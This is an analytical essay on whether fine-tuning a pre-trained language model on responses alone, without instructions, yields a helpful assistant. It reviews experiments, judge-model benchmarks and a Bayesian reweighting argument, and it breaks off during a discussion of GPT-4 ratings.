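# Whether the right distribution of responses is enough to turn a pre-trained language model into a helpful assistant

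## The hypothesis and what would count as confirming it

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to strings of text. Developers first train it to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a large amount of text, much of it from the web. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model, which continues text but usually makes a poor assistant. Turning it into something like ChatGPT takes further training, and researchers disagree about how much the model has to learn at that stage. According to the output-space hypothesis, pre-training has already taught the model which response fits which request, and further training mostly has to teach it what responses look like.

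Given the request "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", an assistant lists the ingredients and then the steps. A base model may instead continue with "Give me a recipe for cake", an example from *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024). This is a sensible continuation, since the request could well come from a list of similar lines. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes four things base models tend to do with a request: repeat the question, invent further questions, add background, and answer in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful. Base models do sometimes answer, then, so any measure of what fine-tuning adds has to start from a baseline above zero.

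The hypothesis is appealing because a base model can often already produce the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how a very large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then drifted to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, gave the same name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped. But because the prompt is an unfinished sentence, the first few words of a continuation also answer it, which is not true of the tiramisu request.

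### Instruction tuning and response tuning

The standard first step from base model to assistant is instruction tuning. Developers collect k pairs of an instruction and a good response, and adjust the model's parameters to minimise

(1/k) Σ −log p(response | instruction)

where the sum runs over the pairs and the bar reads "given". The term −log p is zero when the model gives the response a probability of one, and it grows as that probability falls. In practice the model predicts the response token by token, each time from the instruction and the part of the response that precedes the token. The instruction itself incurs no loss. As Lambert explains, developers mask those tokens so that the model learns to write responses and does not learn to write user queries.

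Response tuning keeps the responses and deletes the instructions. The quantity to minimise becomes

(1/k) Σ −log p(response | empty string)

Response tuning computes the loss on the same response tokens as instruction tuning, but gives the model no explicit information about which response belongs to which request. If x is the instruction and y is the response, instruction tuning directly trains p(y | x), while response tuning trains only p(y), the response distribution. The experiment tests whether p(y | x) improves anyway.

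An instruction and its response have to fit in one string, so developers mark the turns with chat tags. In the format common to the response-tuning experiments, a tag containing the word "user" precedes the instruction, a tag containing the word "assistant" precedes the response, and an end-of-sequence token ends the string. At test time, the software supplies everything up to and including the assistant tag, and the model generates text until it produces the end token. Hewitt and colleagues keep both tags during response tuning and leave the space between them empty. An and Kim (2024), in *Response Tuning*, also remove the user tag, so their training strings start with the assistant tag. In both methods, the fine-tuning data have no instruction in the usual position, so the model first receives one there at test time.

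The words "user" and "assistant" in the tags might by themselves lead a model trained on web text to continue the text as a conversation, in which case the format would explain some of the result. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by replacing the tags with meaningless letters, and their conclusions held.

### From superficial alignment to an adequate output space

The claim comes from a broader one, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, while alignment (here, training it to deal with users) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used". The researchers reasoned that if this is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses,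 three quarters of them from community forums and similar sources and the rest mostly written by hand. They chose varied prompts and kept the style of the responses uniform.

The resulting model did well for its time. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an earlier OpenAI model, in 65%. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons. Zhou and colleagues read 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and judged that 44 met the prompt's requirements and 25 were excellent.

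A thousand examples cannot teach a model much about chemistry or French history, so that knowledge must come from pre-training. But LIMA trained the model on each response together with its prompt, so the experiment cannot show whether the prompts contributed to the result. One of LIMA's side experiments seems relevant but does not settle the question. Smaller models trained on 2,000 question-and-answer pairs from Stack Exchange, where the questions are varied, received higher helpfulness ratings than models trained on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose titles are nearly all "how to" questions. But varied questions also bring varied answers, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two sites may differ in other ways too.

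Another problem, which Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, is that "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never precisely defined. They propose a more precise version of the hypothesis, based on the length of the shortest program that brings a pre-trained model to a given score.

An and Kim narrowed the claim in another way, by specifying which part of fine-tuning might turn a pre-trained model into an assistant. They drew on earlier studies of tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as labelling a review positive or negative. In those studies, showing a model the range of possible labels mattered far more than showing it which label went with which input. An and Kim asked whether the same holds when the answer can be any text. In October 2024, they hypothesized that "establishing an adequate output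 space can enable such a transition" from pre-trained model to helpful and safe assistant, given the capabilities the model gained in pre-training. Later papers and most statisticians would call this "output space" the response distribution.

Hewitt and colleagues, who published a month earlier, ran much the same experiment and were more cautious about what it meant. They also found that training on poems alone produces a fair amount of general instruction following, and concluded that teaching the desired distribution is not crucial either. Their conclusion concerns whether the right response distribution is necessary, while the output-space hypothesis says it is sufficient, or nearly so, and both can be true. But if training on a wrong distribution produces some instruction following, then the instruction following that results from training on the right one cannot all be attributed to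 its being the right distribution.

The published version of An and Kim's paper has a new title and a third author. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2025) hypothesise that pre-training can give a model the ability to comprehend and address instructions. The abstract no longer uses the phrase "output space", and response tuning is now a way to expose that ability. The experiments support both wordings, but different results would count against each. The 2024 hypothesis is about what fine-tuning needs to supply. Because the 2025 hypothesis is about what the base model already contains, it could be true even if training on a response distribution were only one of several ways to expose the ability, or worked less well than full instruction tuning.

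### Three claims of different strength

"Responses are enough" can mean at least three things:

1. Training on responses alone yields recognisable instruction following.
2. It yields parity with instruction tuning on the same data.
3. It yields an assistant as good as those in use.

Testing for recognisable instruction following requires comparing the response-tuned model with the untuned base model under the same chat tags. The hypothesis holds if the response-tuned model answers a wide range of requests on topic, and does so far more often than the base model. A model that had learned only p(y) would refute it by writing polished answers unrelated to the requests, such as a cover letter when the user had asked for something else. Hewitt and colleagues don't set a minimum quality for an answer to count as following an instruction, but they offer a rule of thumb based on comparisons with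 an instruction-tuned model. The kind of text that base models produce wins a low single-digit percentage of these comparisons, while models with reasonable responses win more than about 10%. The rule is loose, but the gap between the two ranges is wide enough to make it usable.

Testing parity requires comparing a model trained only on responses with one trained on the same responses paired with instructions. Both should start from the same base model, with training settings chosen separately for each method, so that only the instructions differ. A win rate of 50%, within the variation between training runs, would confirm parity, provided that tests with checkable answers also show no gap. A shortfall that recurs across base models and datasets would refute it. Such a shortfall would not necessarily refute the output-space hypothesis, which is about most of the change, not all of it. The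 win rate of roughly 43% that Hewitt and colleagues report is below parity but far above the base model's.

The claim about assistants in use is much stronger, because instruction tuning is now only the first stage of training after pre-training. Lambert distinguishes two further kinds of training. Preference fine-tuning rewards the model for responses people prefer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewards it for answers a program can check. The openly documented Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then a short run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning and distilling them into one.

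To confirm the strongest claim, a model trained on responses alone, with no later training stage, would have to match a current product at mathematics, code, tool use, long conversations and refusals. A clear deficit in any of these would refute the claim as a general one. Both response-tuning papers mainly compare their models with instruction-tuned counterparts, so their win rates could at most establish parity with those counterparts. An and Kim nonetheless write of pre-trained models functioning as "desired chat assistants", which encourages the stronger reading. LIMA was compared with real products, but it was trained on instructions as well as responses.

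### The two measures

Most requests to an assistant have no single correct answer, so researchers have another language model judge the responses. The response-tuning experiments use two such tests.

AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions modelled on what people typed into an early public demo. Two models answer each instruction, and a judge (a version of GPT-4) gives the probability that it prefers the first model's answer. The average of these probabilities is the first model's win rate, so a model compared with itself scores 50%. The original version was seriously biased towards longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by comparing a GPT-4 model with itself under different prompts. Against its own ordinary answers, it scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

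Their remedy is a regression. They model the judge's preference as

logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

where the model term captures the general difference in quality and the instruction term allows for some requests being harder than others for a given model. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers, passed through a function that flattens out, so that a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. After fitting all three, they set the length term to zero and compute the win rate again. This estimates what the judge would have preferred had the answers been equally long. The concise and detailed versions now score 41.9% and 51.6%. The ranking of models also moves closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where human users vote between anonymous models, with the rank correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98.

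An and Kim cite that correlation to support their choice of judge, but it is weaker support than it looks because it comes from ranking 38 models of widely different quality. A measure can get such a ranking nearly right and still be off by several points on two models that started out identical.

What a 50% win rate means also depends on the opponent. The public leaderboard uses GPT-4 Turbo, against which Alpaca 7B, a small instruction-tuned model, has a length-controlled win rate of 5.9%. A response-tuned counterpart that matched Alpaca 7B exactly would presumably score about 5.9% too. Hewitt and colleagues and An and Kim instead use the instruction-tuned counterpart as the opponent, which suits the claim of parity but shows almost nothing about how assistants perform in use.

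JustEval, from Lin and colleagues, scores a model's answers without comparing them to another model's. GPT-4 rates the answers to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, giving a reason each time. ChatGPT rates safety on 200 further prompts that ask for something harmful. Human annotators approved 94.1% of a sample of GPT-4's reasons, and human preferences between pairs of answers agreed with the GPT-based judgments 87.8% of the time.

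JustEval's scale separates weak models from strong ones better than it separates strong models from each other. With a plain template, the base model Llama-2-7B gets 3.05 for helpfulness and 3.83 for clarity. Vicuna-7B, the same model fine-tuned on conversations, gets 4.43 and 4.85, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 gets 4.86 and 4.99. Few people who had used both would have placed Vicuna that close to GPT-4. JustEval can therefore show that a response-tuned model is better than its base model, but similar ratings for twins are weak evidence that they are equally good. Agreement between JustEval and AlpacaEval is also weaker confirmation than agreement between independent tests, since 420 of JustEval's 800 ordinary prompts come from AlpacaEval and both rely on GPT-4.

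### What a judge can miss

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) audited 21 models as judges across about 541,000 judgments, with mixed results. Length is now a minor problem, since the correlation between verdict and difference in length was below 0.011 for every judge. Agreement with people is weaker than the usual figures suggest. On MT-Bench, a common set of human preferences, 85% raw agreement corresponds to about 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At least the older judges do even worse at telling whether an answer is correct. GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model in the audit and therefore the closest to the GPT-4 judges in the 2024 experiments, scores 0.45 on MT-Bench but 0.31 on JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scores 0.88 on JudgeBench.

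Random errors by the judge pull every win rate towards 50%, or parity, so a measured shortfall from parity is more trustworthy than a measured tie. Suppose a response-tuned model would win 30% of its comparisons under a perfect judge, but the actual judge picks the wrong answer a fifth of the time. The measured win rate is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. Base models win under 5% in the same experiments, so the judge seldom errs when one answer is plainly bad, but it can err more often when the answers are similar in quality.

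Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested for a subtler failing, in which a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that should change it. They made small edits to scientific claims, and human annotators decided which edits preserved the meaning and which made the claim go beyond its evidence. The seven judges, adjusted to comparable steadiness, kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

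That study concerns overclaiming in science, so applying it to instruction following takes some guesswork. If it does apply, it would be a problem for response tuning. Two models trained on the same responses, one with the instructions and one without, will tend to share a tone, a layout and a typical length. Any harm from leaving out the instructions should appear in how well the answer fits the request. For example, a user might ask for tiramisu without eggs and get a well-presented recipe that uses four. A judge that attends to form and overlooks small changes in content would rate that answer equal to one that left the eggs out.

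Absolute ratings can also be too lenient. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) summarises a comparison of judge models with human exam graders. Only the largest models agreed reasonably well with the graders, and even those tended to mark leniently, which would crowd ratings towards the top of a scale like JustEval's. A panel of judges helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes, so *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats independence of errors as a component of reliability, separate from accuracy and resistance to bias.

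Human raters are a partial remedy. Chen and colleagues found that simple predictors given only the surface form of two answers reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. People may also be responding to form, or form and quality may go together in that data. Benchmarks with checkable answers don't need a judge, but they cover arithmetic and factual questions and leave out most of the letters, plans and recipes that people ask assistants to write.

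## Why training on responses alone could work in principle

Hewitt and colleagues suggest how response tuning could improve the relevance of a model's answers as well as their style, even though it deletes the requests. A base model may already give the right response to a request a higher probability than a good response to some other request, but give a higher probability still to text that isn't a response at all. Making good responses more probable in general would then be enough to make the right one the most probable.

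Bayes' rule, the formula for turning p(x | y) into p(y | x), makes the idea precise. The algebra is standard in classification and speech recognition, but the numerical examples and the application to response tuning are original.

### Reweighting the responses

Let p be the base model's probabilities, with x for the instruction and y for the response as before. The probability of the pair is

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y)

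Here p(y) measures how common the response is overall, and p(x | y) how likely it is that this particular request came before it. Suppose that tuning replaces p(y) with a new distribution q(y), in which good responses are common, and leaves p(x | y) as it was. Tiramisu recipes become more common, but when one appears, the chance that a request for tiramisu preceded it is the same as before. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a response given an instruction is

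q(y | x) = q(y) p(x | y) / Σ q(y′) p(x | y′)

where the sum runs over all responses y′. But p(x | y) equals p(y | x) p(x) / p(y), and p(x) is the same for every response, so it cancels. This leaves

q(y | x) = p(y | x) w(y) / Z(x), with w(y) = q(y) / p(y)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight w(y) is the factor by which tuning makes a response more or less common. It depends on the response, not the instruction, so the tuned model's information about which response fits which request comes entirely from the base model's p(y | x).

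Statisticians call this kind of change prior shift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease classifier still in use during an outbreak. The disease has become more common but its symptoms are the same, so the classifier's probabilities are wrong in a predictable way. Multiplying each probability by the ratio of its class's new frequency to its old one, then rescaling so they sum to one, corrects them.

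### Tiramisu with numbers

Take the request "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" and three possible continuations. The probabilities and weights are invented for illustration.

| Continuation | Base probability | Weight | Product | Share after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another request, such as one for cake | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 1.1% |
| The tiramisu recipe | 0.008 | 100 | 0.8 | 97.7% |
| A biography | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 1.2% |

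Reweighting the base model raises the probability that it writes the recipe from less than 1% to about 98%. The recipe and the biography have the same weight, so the recipe is 80 times as probable as the biography both before and after reweighting. All of the recipe's added probability comes from the other request, which was 112 times as probable as the recipe and is now about 1/89 as probable.

The weights are large but not unreasonable. They would fit a base model that, without an instruction, writes text that reads as a good response about 1% of the time, and a tuned model that does so about 99% of the time.

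The example overstates the case for the method by comparing the recipe with only one unrelated response, the biography. A base model could write a great many such responses, and eighty of them, each as probable as the biography, would together be as probable as the recipe. Recipes also come in many versions, but the fitting responses combined have to be more probable than all the unrelated good responses combined. That is a stronger condition than a fitting response being more probable than any single unrelated one.

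### A ratio that a shared weight cannot change

Now suppose the user also asks for the quantities in grams. The base model gives a recipe in cups a probability of 0.004 and a recipe in grams 0.003. Both are good responses in general, so both get a weight of 100, and the recipe in cups is still the more likely of the two, at 57%. A weight of 10,000 would give the same result, because multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves their ratio at 4:3.

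In practice the weights might differ a little. If most recipes in the training data use grams, tuning might give the metric recipe twice the weight of the other, raising its share to 60%. But the next user, who asks for cups, would then be less likely to get them. Training on responses alone can change the default, but following a request to depart from it takes a weight that depends on the instruction, which instruction tuning can learn. If the metric recipe had a weight of 300 when the request mentions grams, and the other recipe stayed at 100, the metric recipe's share would be 69%.

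Both response-tuning papers use greedy decoding, where the model outputs the most probable token at every step. This makes small differences in probability matter more. If the 4:3 preference for cups also holds at the token where the two recipes diverge, the model will write the recipe in cups every time. Likewise, a model that only slightly favors the right answer would give it consistently.

### The same algebra in published work

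The closest precedent comes from speech recognition, where the recording corresponds to the instruction and the transcript to the response. *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion* (McDermott, Sak and Variani, 2020) adapts a recogniser trained on YouTube audio to voice search. People say different things to a search engine than they do on YouTube, but a given sentence sounds roughly the same in both places, so the paper assumes that the probability of the audio given the words is roughly unchanged. It then multiplies the recogniser's probabilities by the ratio of the words' probability in voice search to their probability on YouTube. This reduced the word error rate from 17.5% to 12.5% without any training on voice search audio.

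However, weighting by the full ratio that Bayes' rule calls for overcorrected. On development data, it reduced the error rate from 18.0% with no weight to 16.3%, while the square root of the ratio reduced it to 13.1%.

A similar formula appears in work on reinforcement learning. Developers often reward a language model for good text while penalising it for moving far from the base model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model under this objective has probabilities equal to

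base probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where β is the strength of the penalty. They read this as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, point out that any fine-tuned model fits this form if one defines the reward as the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities to the base model's. This is true by definition, so it doesn't support the output-space hypothesis. Their ratio depends on both the instruction and the response. Idealised response tuning requires a much more specific ratio that, apart from normalisation, depends only on the response, as if a judge had scored the responses without seeing the instructions.

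In one of their examples, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A small base model gives high probabilities to two cities and to his year of birth, whereas its fine-tuned version answers only with cities. A weight that ignored the question could not reliably produce this change, because a year is a good response when someone asks for the year.

Models generate one token at a time, but w(y) applies to whole responses. For each possible next token, the formula multiplies the base model's probability by a factor proportional to the average of w(y) over the responses the base model would go on to write from there. That average depends on the instruction. For example, after the tiramisu request, "Give" probably begins another request, so tuning should make it less probable. After "How do I calm a barking dog?", it may begin a piece of advice, so tuning should make it more probable.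 Evidence that tuning changes token probabilities differently for different instructions is therefore compatible with a weight that does not depend on the instruction.

Calculating these averages exactly is impractical for a real model, so Mitchell and colleagues multiply the probabilities and normalise them at each token, which only approximates reweighting whole responses. Hewitt and colleagues use the same kind of token-by-token product to apply their hand-written rules.

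### What has to be true of the base model and the training

The argument holds only if the base model ranks fitting responses above unfitting ones, even when it would almost never write either. If it gave the biography a higher probability than the recipe, equal weights would produce a model that answers a request for a dessert recipe with a well-organised biography. An and colleagues suggest that models could learn the right ranking from question-and-answer threads on sites such as Stack Exchange, which are common in pre-training data. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether base models have learned it by measuring their rankings directly.

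For this training to work, what the model learns after an empty instruction must carry over to prompts that contain a real one. The training loss doesn't require this, since a network could in principle reach the same loss by writing good responses after an empty instruction and behaving exactly like the base model after any other. An and colleagues' version also drops the user tag, so what the model learns must carry over to prompts that differ even more from those in training.

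Some carry-over is likely because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. But for the same reason, training could damage the link between instructions and responses. The model doesn't store p(y) and p(x | y) separately, so gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, cannot simply change one and hold the other fixed. Korbak and colleagues distinguish defining the desired distribution from getting a model to approximate it, and Bayes' rule helps only with defining it.

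Speech researchers have run into this second problem. *Internal Language Model Adaptation with Text-Only Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Meng, Gaur and colleagues, 2021) trained part of a recogniser on text alone with the audio's contribution set to zero, much as response tuning leaves the instruction empty. The paper warned that this part could forget how to work with the audio. Updating all of that part reduced the error rate on spoken commands only from 12.81% to 11.93%. When the recogniser had first learned both to transcribe audio and to predict text without it, the same text-only training reduced the error rate from 12.55% to 9.67%.

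A base language model is arguably more like the second recogniser, since pre-training teaches it to predict text both after a question and at the start of a document. This is a reason to expect that what it learns from responses alone will carry over fairly well to answering instructions. The analogy is loose, because the recogniser has a separate component for audio, while a language model uses the same network to read the instruction and write the response.

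Futami and Kawahara (2026), in *Merging the Knowledge of LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared explicit reweighting with a method that merges language models' knowledge into the recogniser's parameters. They fine-tuned language models on text from the old and new domains, then added the new model's parameter changes to the recogniser and subtracted the old model's. On Japanese academic talks, this lowered the character error rate from 13.9% to 13.3%, while explicit reweighting lowered it to 12.5%. When they increased the contribution of the new language model, recognition collapsed. Adding parameter changes isn't the same as training on responses, but the result suggests that a change learned from text alone may not have the same effect as multiplying probabilities.

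*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a different account that makes carry-over less surprising. It says that a base model can simulate many characters, and that training on a response makes the characters who would give that response to that input more probable. Applied to response tuning, this would mean that a character who writes clear and helpful text after an empty instruction will probably also do so after a real one.

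This account differs from a fixed w(y). Making careful writers more probable should also help with the recipe in grams, because a careful writer pays attention to what the user asked for. The ratio of 4:3 could then improve even though the training data contained no instructions. Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully their model accounts for assistants, and they propose it for post-training generally, where the inputs are usually present.

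### Predictions

If response tuning works roughly as the formula describes, several results should follow:

- It should do well on ordinary requests, such as those for recipes, explanations and cover letters, where the base model already separates the right response from unrelated ones by a wide margin.
- It should do worse where the base model barely separates the candidates, as with exact formats or several conditions at once. An and colleagues did find a shortfall on requests of this kind.
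- The gap to instruction tuning should shrink as base models get better at telling fitting responses from unfitting ones.
- Training on refusals should produce selective refusal only to the extent that the base model already finds a refusal more probable after a harmful request than after a harmless one.
- Methods that leave the base model's parameters unchanged should also be able to bring out the ranking.

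If the weight is fixed, training only on poems should also make poems far more probable after every request, so a user who asked for a tiramisu recipe would tend to get a poem about tiramisu. Hewitt and colleagues found instead that models trained on one narrow task mostly kept to the style of the training data only when a request resembled the training requests. But those models saw instructions during training, so they could have learned a weight that depends on the instruction. The result is therefore evidence against w(y) as a general description of fine-tuning, but it leaves open whether w(y) describes response tuning.

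A more direct test would compare the probabilities of the same two responses, y and y′, after many different instructions, before and after response tuning. Under the idealised formula, tuning should change the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities by log w(y) − log w(y′), whatever the instruction. If it moves further towards whichever response fits the instruction better, then training on responses alone has improved the mapping from instructions to responses, and the hypothesis would be wrong about where some of the improvement comes from.

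## Experiments that train only on responses

Researchers tried corrupting the instructions before anyone removed them entirely. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, used a collection of more than 800 English tasks, some with free-text answers and some with a short list of permitted answers. Each prompt contained a definition of the task, one or two solved examples and the input. Kung and Peng fine-tuned T5, a 770-million-parameter model, on 756 of the tasks and tested it on 119 others.

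In one experiment, they cut the task definitions down. If a task had a fixed set of answers, they kept only the answers, so a paragraph asking which of two sentences makes a story implausible became "Label: 1. Label: 2." If the answer was free text, they removed the whole definition. Models trained on the cut-down definitions scored almost as well as models trained on the full ones. In another experiment, they kept the definitions but replaced the solved example with one that had a wrong answer in the right format. With up to 50 training items per task, wrong examples worked almost as well as right ones, and at 200 items the right ones had only a slight advantage.

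A comparison with random guessing helps explain this. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, untuned T5 gave a permitted answer 27% of the time and the correct one 12.8% of the time. After training on a single item per task, those figures rose to 97% and 43%. But picking a permitted answer at random is correct 42.6% of the time, so nearly all of the early improvement could have come from learning to give a permitted answer. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the models did eventually learn more than which answers were permitted.

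These experiments are a precedent for response tuning but not an example of it, because the input stayed in every prompt and Kung and Peng always left one part of the instructions intact when they removed or damaged another. A model given two solved analogies hardly needs a definition of the task to attempt a third. Models tuned on the varied requests of ordinary users also seem to rely more on definitions. When the definitions were cut down, Alpaca-7B, tested without further training, lost 3.4 points on tasks with fixed answers and 9.6 points on free-text tasks, where the score measures overlap with a reference answer.

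Random guessing also fails when the answer can be anything, so response tuning is a harder test than Kung and Peng's. A model that learns only which answers are permissible should fail nearly every time.

### A thousand responses and no instructions

The first response-tuning experiment by John Hewitt and colleagues grew out of another project, in which Hewitt was making instructions progressively worse. As the extreme case, he deleted them entirely. He more or less expected this to fail and ran the experiment to make sure.

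Hewitt and colleagues trained all the parameters of two seven-billion-parameter base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on the 1,030 responses in LIMA. For comparison, they trained an instruction-tuned version of each model on the same responses together with their instructions. They chose the number of passes through the data, between 5 and 20, separately for each method by measuring each candidate's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo on 56 validation instructions, which they wrote partly by hand and partly with GPT-4. They then trained each version five times and compared the two versions of each model on AlpacaEval. The table also includes two control experiments.

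| Base model | Training | Win rate against the twin | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 2.4% | 0.14 |
| Llama-2-7B | Responses only | 43.3% | 1.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Responses only, meaningless chat tags | 41.8% | 0.84 |
| OLMo-7B | None | 4.7% | 0.57 |
| OLMo-7B | Responses only | 43.7% | 1.7 |
| OLMo-7B | Responses only, restated instructions removed | 43.3% | 5.3 |

The response-tuned models clearly follow instructions. Their win rates are at least nine times those of the untuned models and far above the 10% that Hewitt and colleagues associate with reasonable responses.

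They also fall short of parity by more than chance can easily explain. Llama's shortfall of 6.7 points is about six times the standard deviation between its training runs, and OLMo's shortfall of 6.3 points is nearly four times the standard deviation between its own. The choice of test instructions adds a little uncertainty. With 805 instructions, the standard error would be about 1.7 points if every comparison were a plain win or loss.

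We can measure how much of the change response tuning produces by converting the win rates into chess (Elo) ratings, where equal differences in rating multiply the odds of winning by equal factors. The response-tuned Llama model is 47 points below the instruction-tuned one, and the untuned model is 644 points below it, so response tuning covers 93% of the distance. The same calculation for OLMo gives 92%.

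Those percentages probably make the hypothesis look stronger than it is. An untuned model rates poorly mainly because it doesn't answer or doesn't stop, and almost any training that fixes this will raise its ratings a lot. The calculation can't separate the points a model gains by producing something readable from those it gains by producing a response that fits the instruction.

### Whether the instructions got back in

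Hewitt and colleagues looked in two places for traces of the instructions in the training data, because any that remained would weaken the result.

Hewitt and colleagues first tested the chat tags by replacing "user" and "assistant" with the letters A and B and choosing the number of training passes again. The response-tuned Llama model won 41.8% of its comparisons with an instruction-tuned model that used the same letters, 1.5 points less than with the original tags. They acknowledge that this drop may be real, but it is much smaller than the roughly 40 points that separate both versions from the base model. They did not repeat this test on OLMo.

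The responses themselves could also have supplied the instructions, because some begin by restating the request. In LIMA, for example, the answer to a question about planting trees for carbon offsets opens by introducing a list of common concerns about doing so. A model trained on enough openings like this could learn to restate whatever the user asked and then answer its own restatement. Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify 99 such responses among the 1,030 and rewrite them without the opening, then retrained both OLMo models. The average win rate fell only slightly, from 43.7% to 43.3%.

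But the five runs now varied three times as much as before, and nobody has explained why. With a standard deviation of 5.3 points, the average of five runs has a standard error of about 2.4 points. That is precise enough to rule out restatement as the main cause of the result, but restatement could still contribute a few points. GPT-4 may also have missed some cases.

Rewriting a response cannot remove every trace of the request. A recipe for tiramisu reveals within a line or two that someone wanted tiramisu, and after that the training rewards the model for staying on the subject. This is probably not a serious objection, because a base model can already stay on a subject. Response tuning never shows the model a request in the user's turn followed by a first sentence that addresses it, yet the tuned models can still begin their responses this way.

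The figures for OLMo also differ without explanation. The main results give 43.7%, but a caption in the appendix gives 36%. An and colleagues, who tried response tuning on OLMo-7B as a side experiment, measured 37% against its instruction-tuned counterpart. They used a different training method, so the agreement with the lower figure may be a coincidence. If the lower figure is correct, OLMo's shortfall is more than twice as large as the main results suggest.

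### Four base models, three datasets and human raters

An and colleagues' main experiments cover more ground. They used four base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B, and the responses from three datasets:

- Alpaca has 52,000 examples, with responses by GPT-4 in the version they used.
- Dolly has 15,000 examples that people wrote by hand.
- LIMA has about 1,000.

They froze each base model and trained low-rank adapters instead of changing all the parameters. An adapter is a pair of narrow matrices whose product is added to one of the model's large weight matrices, so there are far fewer numbers to learn. Hewitt and colleagues got a similar result by training all the parameters, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on which method is used.

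Three undergraduates at an English-language university rated the answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions. They saw two models' answers side by side in random order and marked each as excellent, sufficient or not acceptable. The table gives the share they found acceptable, meaning excellent or sufficient. In the last three columns, the first figure is for response tuning and the second for instruction tuning.

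| Base model | Untuned | Alpaca | Dolly | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 97% / 99% | 87% / 96% | 87% / 93% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6% | 96% / 98% | 84% / 98% | 92% / 95% |
| Mistral-7B | 4% | 95% / 99% | 89% / 96% | 96% / 96% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1% | 87% / 92% | 81% / 93% | 83% / 86% |

Even the worst response-tuned model, Gemma-2-2B trained on Dolly, rose from 1% to 81%. This is the best evidence for the weakest of the three claims, that training on responses alone yields recognisable instruction following, because it rests on human judgements rather than a judge model's and holds for every base model and dataset in the study.

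Leaving out the instructions roughly doubled the failure rate. Averaged over the twelve pairs, raters rejected about 10% of the response-tuned models' answers, compared with about 5% of the instruction-tuned models'. For Llama-3.1-8B on Dolly, the rate rose from 3% to 13%. The difference looks smaller in the acceptance rates because raters accepted nearly every answer from both kinds of model.

Dolly has the widest gap for all four base models. The amount of data can't be the reason, since Dolly is in the middle for size, and LIMA, with a fraction of the examples, has a gap about as small as Alpaca's. The reason may be that Dolly's answers are terser and so contain less information about the request. The models trained on Dolly get the lowest marks for depth on JustEval, which is weak evidence for this explanation.

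"Acceptable" is also a lenient standard, because the guidelines allowed a sufficient answer to miss minor requirements. In one example that An and colleagues print, a user planning a trip to Japan asks for three street foods and asks which is the most iconic. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B describes three and picks takoyaki. The response-tuned version describes the same three and praises each, but never picks one. An and colleagues describe both answers as adequate. Many readers would agree, but the second leaves part of the question unanswered, which is the kind of failure one would expect if leaving instructions out of training mattered.

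The ratings have weaknesses. The paper doesn't report how often the three students agreed, and raters who see two answers together may mark one down because the other is better. An and colleagues also used the same training settings for both methods and report only one result for each model, so a gap of two or three points in any single cell could be chance. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance, because the response-tuned model is behind in eleven of the twelve pairs and tied in the other.

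### GPT-4's ratings

On JustEval, the response-tuned model scores slightly lower overall than the instruction-tuned model in all twelve pairs, by 0.07 to 0.38 points. Llama-3.1-8B trained on Alpaca scores 4.00 with response tuning and 4.22 with instruction tuning, while the untuned model scores 2.12.

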